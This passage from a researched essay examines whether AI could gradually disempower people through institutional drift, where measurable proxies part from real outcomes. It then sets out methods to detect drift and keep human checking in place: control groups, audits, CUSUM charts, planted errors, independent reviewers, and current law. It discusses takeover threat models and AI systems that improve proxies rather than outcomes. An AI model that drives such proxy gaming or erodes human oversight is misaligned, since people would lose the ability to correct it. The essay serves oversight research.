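A related objection is that an AI system that tried to do what its users wanted would tell them when a target had stopped serving its purpose. Christiano can accept this, because his argument assumes that developers have failed to build such systems. It is a more serious challenge for Kulveit and colleagues. David Duvenaud, a co-author, answered it in an interview with Robert Wiblin in August 2025, arguing that people could lose control even if every AI did exactly what it was told. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He expects people to hand over more and more power voluntarily, even to systems aligned with their users.

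A bank's AI system would report a gap to its user, the bank, which might prefer to keep its sales target. In earlier cases, an honest system would often have told institutions little that they didn't know, because the people in charge already had the information and did nothing. Before Robodebt began, lawyers warned that its method did not fit the law. The European Commission has proposed delaying a correction to the official emissions figures for plug-in hybrids, although its own data show the gap.

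But AI systems could also help people check official claims. A benefit claimant with a capable and loyal assistant could check a demand in minutes, and a journalist could compare thousands of official figures. If everyone had such an assistant, this might strengthen error correction more than automation weakens it. Neither Kulveit and colleagues nor their critics show which effect would be larger.

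### What correction has depended on

In the cases from industry and government, faults were usually corrected, though often after years and often because of outsiders. These outsiders needed data that the institution did not control, the standing to make it respond, and enough skill to see the fault. For instance, researchers could compare official emissions figures with drivers' own fuel records, and a Robodebt claimant could take the government to court.

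This record makes oversight look better than it is, because it can't include gaps that nobody discovered. It still makes the argument about catastrophe easier to test. Drift would become impossible to correct if outsiders lost their data, their standing or their skill in most institutions at about the same time.

Human overseers would lose their data if the system that provided a service also produced the only record of how well it worked. An AI tutor might teach children, set their tests and keep their marks, and governments might then drop separate national tests to save money. Niu gives an older example of how control over information turns into power. In Tang-dynasty China, court eunuchs began as messengers who carried the emperor's military orders to regional commanders. They gradually came to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and so which problems he treated as urgent.

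People can lose the standing to correct an error even when the facts are plain. Niu also retells the story of Zhao Gao, a minister of the Qin dynasty, who presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed with him and some said nothing, and he later prosecuted those who had called it a deer. Everyone at court could see the deer, but it was no longer safe to call it one. Zhao Gao was plotting to seize power, so the story illustrates how correction fails, not how drift begins. A modern state could reach a similar result without threatening anyone, by passing a law that defined the correct benefit as whatever the software calculated. A claimant would then have no grounds for arguing that the amount was wrong.

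Skill may be the first of the three to be lost. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people and firms have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect machines to take it over, even if the machines can't yet do the work. For example, fewer young people might train as auditors or translators, and in twenty years there would be fewer experts who could check a machine's results.

Some changes have strengthened outsiders. Most new cars in the EU now record their own fuel use, and digital records have given researchers evidence that nobody had in the 1990s. The evidence so far does not show that outsiders are becoming weaker overall.

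### Which steps have evidence

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe the slow route in four steps: people transfer important decisions to AI, lose meaningful influence over them, lose any realistic way of restoring that influence, and never regain it. They say each step needs its own evidence. Delegation alone is weak evidence of the later steps, because people who delegate may keep the right to overrule a system and the means to replace it.

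One weakness of the argument is that prosperity can't count as evidence against it, because Christiano predicts that life will seem to improve for some time. To be testable, a theory of unnoticed decline has to make predictions about something other than prosperity, such as how well people can still find and correct faults.

| Step | Support so far | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Proxies part from outcomes while people or machines improve them | School tests, car emissions, experiments on training AI models | Independent measures that keep pace with most targets for many years |
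| AI makes measurable goals advance faster than others | Experiments on AI models, but little evidence from institutions | Institutions that adopt AI improve just as fast on outcomes that take years to judge |
| Institutions serve people partly because they need their work | The history of taxation and armies, and the analogy with oil states | States that stop needing their citizens' work go on serving them as well as before |
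| People lose the ability to correct the gap | Scattered examples, with some changes in the opposite direction | Outsiders find and correct faults in AI-run systems as quickly as in older ones |
| The loss affects most institutions at once and is permanent | Reasoning only | Governments and companies regularly take decisions back from AI systems |

The share of income that goes to workers is one figure to watch. If it stayed near 60 percent in the United States after AI could do most jobs, the claim that AI will remove the need for human work would look wrong. A large fall would support that claim but would not show that institutions had stopped serving people.

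Because the argument needs all five steps, modest disagreements about each one lead to very different conclusions. If each step has an 80 percent chance, assuming that the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has a 33 percent chance, but if each has a 50 percent chance, that falls to 3 percent. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, estimated in 2024 a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. Nobody can calculate such a number from the evidence in the table, because the last two steps, which decide whether drift becomes a catastrophe, have the least evidence.

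## How can drift be detected and checking kept up?

People can correct drift only if somebody measures the outcome separately and has the power to act on the result. Both tend to lapse as staff change and budgets shrink, so a method for detecting drift has to be accurate and cheap enough to keep using for years.

### Independent measurements and control groups

An institution should take its first independent measurement before a new system starts, because later measurements alone may not show whether a metric has drifted or fit poorly from the start. The measurement can be small and cheap. The federal test that exposed inflated scores in Kentucky and Texas covered only a sample of pupils.

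A control group shows whether the system still does better than the alternative. The institution picks a small share of cases at random and handles them without the system. Suppose a job centre uses software to choose who gets training, but lets advisers choose for a random 5 percent of jobseekers. In the first year, 50 percent of the software's group find work and 45 percent of the control group do. Four years later, 56 percent of each group find work. The rate for the software's group has risen by 6 percentage points, but the software no longer does better than the advisers, so the rise probably came from a better labour market.

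Advisers who still decide some cases without the software keep the skills they need to check it, and those cases can serve as a control group. The main drawback is that one group gets worse service than the other, which is hard to justify when the decision concerns medical treatment or custody. A control group also can't reveal an effect that reaches everyone, such as a change in what publishers post on Facebook.

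### How many decisions to audit

In a random audit, people who did not make the original decisions redo a random sample of them.

Suppose 2 percent of an agency's decisions were wrong in one year, and it wants to know whether the rate has since doubled to 4 percent. It accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change (its statistical power). The number of cases it has to audit in each of the two years is:

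n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent risk and the 80 percent chance. Auditors would expect to find about 23 wrong decisions in the first sample and 46 in the second. Smaller changes need far larger samples:

| Rise in wrong decisions | Cases to audit in each year |
|---|---|
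| 2% to 2.5% | 13,800 |
| 2% to 3% | 3,820 |
| 2% to 4% | 1,140 |
| 2% to 6% | 370 |

The first row matters most for drift. If the rate climbs by half a point a year, an agency needs about 13,800 cases a year to notice the rise by comparing each year with the one before, but only 1,140 if it compares the fifth year with the first.

Auditing 1,140 cases at half an hour each takes one person about 14 weeks. The number of cases needed hardly depends on how many decisions the agency makes, so audits take a smaller share of a large agency's staff time.

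The calculation assumes that auditors can recognise a wrong decision. In the invented housing department, about 2.5 percent of the repairs listed as resolved in year 1 had not fixed the fault, rising to about 23 percent in year 6. These figures assume that every fault inspectors found fixed was also listed as resolved. Auditors who visited about 40 of those flats each year would probably detect the change, but auditors who checked only the paperwork would not. Similarly, checking Robodebt debts by repeating the income averaging would have confirmed them.

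Audit results can also become a target. American states recheck a random sample of food-stamp cases every year, and federal reviewers recheck some of those. States earned bonuses for low error rates and risked penalties for high ones. In 2015 the Agriculture Department's inspector general reported that states had used the review process to explain away errors, sometimes with consultants' help. The department published no national error rate for 2015 or 2016. The 2017 rate, measured under tighter procedures, was 6.3 percent of benefits, up from 3.7 percent in 2014. Some of that rise may be real, but the earlier figure was probably too low. Congress abolished the bonuses in 2018.

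### Control charts

A control chart can reveal drift sooner than a comparison of two years, which has to wait until the second year ends. The agency plots results as they arrive and investigates when they pass a set limit. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart suits slow changes because it adds up small deviations from the expected level.

Suppose auditors check 100 random decisions a week and normally find two wrong. Each week they subtract three from the number of wrong decisions and add the result to a running total, which they reset to zero if it becomes negative. They investigate when the total exceeds five. If the weekly counts are 4, 5, 3, 5 and 4, the total runs 1, 3, 3, 5 and 6, so they investigate in the fifth week. No single week's count would have alarmed them, since even at the old error rate a count of five or more occurs by chance about once in 20 weeks.

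If managers update the normal rate on such a chart every year, they may unintentionally keep a slow rise from ever passing the limit.

### When predictions change the treatment

Control charts usually assume that a system does not affect the results used to judge it. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues examine what happens when it does in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2024). Their example is a model that predicts which patients will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. A doctor who sees a high risk can book a follow-up appointment. If the appointment keeps the patient well, a correct warning looks like a false alarm.

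Leaving out the patients who had appointments does not solve this. Suppose the model warns about 1,000 patients, of whom 500 are very ill. Without appointments, 80 percent of the very ill and 40 percent of the others would return, so 60 percent of the warnings are right. Doctors book appointments for 90 percent of the very ill and 50 percent of the others. The rest are the only patients who show what happens without one:

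| Patients | No appointment | Returned | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very ill | 50 | 40 | 10 | 500 | 400 |
| Others | 250 | 100 | 2 | 500 | 200 |
| Total | 300 | 140 | | 1,000 | 600 |

Only 140 of the 300, or 47 percent, returned. The figure would have been 60 percent if doctors had ignored the warnings and booked appointments for both groups at the same rate, so the model looks worse than it is. Monitoring staff could therefore mistake doctors' growing trust in the model for a decline in its accuracy.

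The weights correct this by counting each very ill patient who got no appointment as ten patients, because such a patient had a one in ten chance of getting none. The method needs some patients of every kind to go without an appointment. Feng and colleagues warn that this becomes less likely the more accurate the model is, presumably because doctors then follow it more closely. Staff must also spend time learning how doctors respond to the model before they can start monitoring. And they have to assume that the records include everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's health, an assumption they can't verify.

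A hospital could avoid that assumption by assigning appointments partly at random. In simulations where patients' risk suddenly rose, randomising sped up detection when the change affected patients with appointments, but slowed it when the change affected patients without them, because ordinary practice left more patients without appointments. A chart that did not account for the doctors' response was the fastest when risk rose for everyone, partly because appointments had already lowered the model's apparent accuracy, but it was among the slowest in some other settings.

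The most sensitive of the corrected methods checked whether the model's forecasts were too extreme for any group of patients. An alarm from this method can mean either that the model has got worse or that it was badly calibrated from the start. Feng and colleagues also mention that a hospital might be more likely to readmit an emergency patient because the model had once rated that patient as high-risk. Readmission would then no longer be an independent measure.

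All these charts compare forecasts with readmissions, which are a proxy for health. A hospital that turned sick patients away would have fewer readmissions, and no chart of this kind would show the harm.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

To measure reviewers' attention, a supervisor can plant cases with known errors among the ordinary ones, count how many the reviewers catch, and remove the rest before anyone acts on them. Suppose a supervisor plants 50 errors a month:

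| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Real errors caught | 24 | 24 |
| Real errors present (estimate) | 30 | 40 |
| Real errors missed (estimate) | 6 | 16 |

Reviewers caught 80 percent of the planted errors in January, so the 24 real errors they caught were probably about 80 percent of the real errors present. In June they caught the same number of real errors but probably missed more than twice as many as in January. These estimates assume that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Planted errors could also show whether GitHub's reviewers approve more AI proposals because the code has improved or because they have stopped looking closely.

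For years, airports have tested screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into images of real luggage and then telling them whether they noticed. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in the laboratory that short sessions with frequent targets and feedback helped people keep finding targets once they became rare again. But inserted pictures test only part of the job. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried fake bombs or weapons through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts.

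Most planted errors are tests of case review. To test target review, the housing department could plant a repair ticket whose form is filled in perfectly even though the flat's tap still leaks, and see whether anyone asks about the tap.

### Power to override and independent reviewers

Finding a fault achieves little if the reviewer can't act on it. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

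Software can also take away officials' discretion without any change in the written rules. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, describes how US Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed the option to recommend release from its risk-assessment tool, and cites an estimate that this halved releases. Talbert also warns that a lawful line of reasoning left out of mandatory software never enters the record, so a court has no reason to ask why it is missing.

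Evidence is mixed on whether overrides improve decisions. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County often rejected wrong scores, but judges in Kentucky overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants. Overrides also make decisions less consistent, which is the government's main argument in the Australian aged-care dispute. An institution can limit this inconsistency by auditing a random sample of overrides.

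The evidence for independent reviewers is stronger. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes an experiment that Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran with the state regulator. They assigned auditors to some factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered most. It also left the pollution standard unchanged, and auditors can report honestly against a standard that measures the wrong thing.

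### Expiry dates, appeals and published results

An expiry date makes an institution decide whether to renew a target instead of keeping it by default. There is little direct evidence that this works for targets. Colorado applied the idea to whole agencies in 1976 with the first general "sunset" law, and about 35 other states followed within a few years. Several later suspended or repealed their laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of staff time and closed few agencies. Changing a measure can correct drift, as when Europe's new car-emissions test removed most of the gap between test results and emissions on the road at once, but the gap can then start to grow again. A change also interrupts the record needed to detect drift, unless the institution runs the old and new measures side by side for a while.

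Appeals correct individual mistakes and can expose a general fault, but only if people use them. In 2023, private insurers in the US Medicare Advantage programme fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment. According to the health-policy organisation KFF, patients appealed about 12 percent of the refusals, and insurers reversed about 82 percent of those at least in part. Nobody knows how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong, but insurers could estimate the number cheaply by reviewing a random sample.

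Publishing results lets outsiders check for drift, but the results can also become a target. New York State began publishing death rates for heart-bypass surgery around 1990. The rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell from 4.2 percent in 1989 to 2.5 percent in 1992. But *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove et al., 2003) found that publishing these rates in New York and Pennsylvania had led surgeons to choose healthier patients, and that sicker patients did worse as a result. An institution can reduce this risk by publishing results for a whole service rather than for individual staff, although patients then can't use them to choose a surgeon.

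### What the law requires

Most rules on automated decisions concentrate on case review:

| Rule | Case review | Target review | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | No | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | No | Possible but not required | Guidance due by September 2027 |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Yes, if the person asks | No | In force since 5 February 2026 |
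| Australia's framework for government decisions | Probably | Undecided | Planned |
| US bank supervisors' guidance | No | Partly | Not binding |

The EU's AI Act has its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or access to essential services. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, reverse a result "in any particular situation", and stop the system. According to the Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor the system according to the developer's instructions. Organisations could meet both duties and still easily miss a developer's poor choice of target. They must also keep the system's automatic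 logs for at least six months, which is far too short to show a gap growing over years.

According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, developers must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Those requirements include accuracy, but the American health algorithm could have met that one for years. The article lets developers use data from other sources, so the Commission's guidance could encourage them to use independent outcome measures.

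Most of these duties will apply later than planned. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, Articles 14 and 26 will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. It also replaces a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a duty to take measures that support their learning. Article 72 may follow a different timetable, because Digital Policy Alert lists it as applying to AI in some regulated products since 2 August 2026.

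In the UK, Article 22C covers significant decisions that use personal data and involve no meaningful human participation. The person affected can get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards do not apply when an official plays a meaningful part, even if AI strongly influenced the outcome. A public body can therefore avoid them by adding a human step, so Green's criticism of oversight rules applies here. Whether that step is enough depends on how strictly regulators and courts interpret "meaningful". The EDPS suggests that organisations treat a system as autonomous if their staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

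*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) argues that older British law could fill part of the gap. In the 1976 Tameside case, the House of Lords held that an education secretary had not informed himself properly before ordering a council to carry out an earlier plan to replace its grammar schools. Huq proposes that courts apply this duty to inquire to an AI system's suitability and reliability, as well as to the facts of the individual case. That would bring the duty close to target review, but courts intervene only when no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient.

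In late 2024, the Australian government began consulting on a planned framework for automated decisions, in response to the Robodebt Royal Commission. The commission's recommendations on explanations and appeals would strengthen the review of individual cases. Publishing the rules and algorithms and letting a separate body audit them could support the review of targets, if that body may question what an agency measures as well as how accurately it calculates.

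US bank supervisors come closest to calling for target review, but they do not require banks to do it. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), replacing the 2011 text that had shaped banks' practice. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It calls for a clear statement of a model's purpose, regular comparison of its results with real outcomes, and "effective challenge" by independent experts with enough influence to change the model. A bank that compared predicted and actual defaults could have seen the subprime gap widen, although two years late. The comparison is less useful if the model accurately predicts the wrong thing.

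The 2011 guidance called for banks to review each model at least once a year, while the new guidance lets the frequency vary with the model and its use. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The new guidance excludes software that only applies fixed rules, and the EU Act's definition of AI generally does too, so probably neither would cover a calculation like Robodebt's.

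The US guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about such models. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for Australia's industry department, that groups of agents can overload human oversight faster than people can intervene. For now, a bank that replaces a conventional scoring model with an AI agent has to rely on its own general risk rules, even though its staff may find the agent's decisions harder to check.
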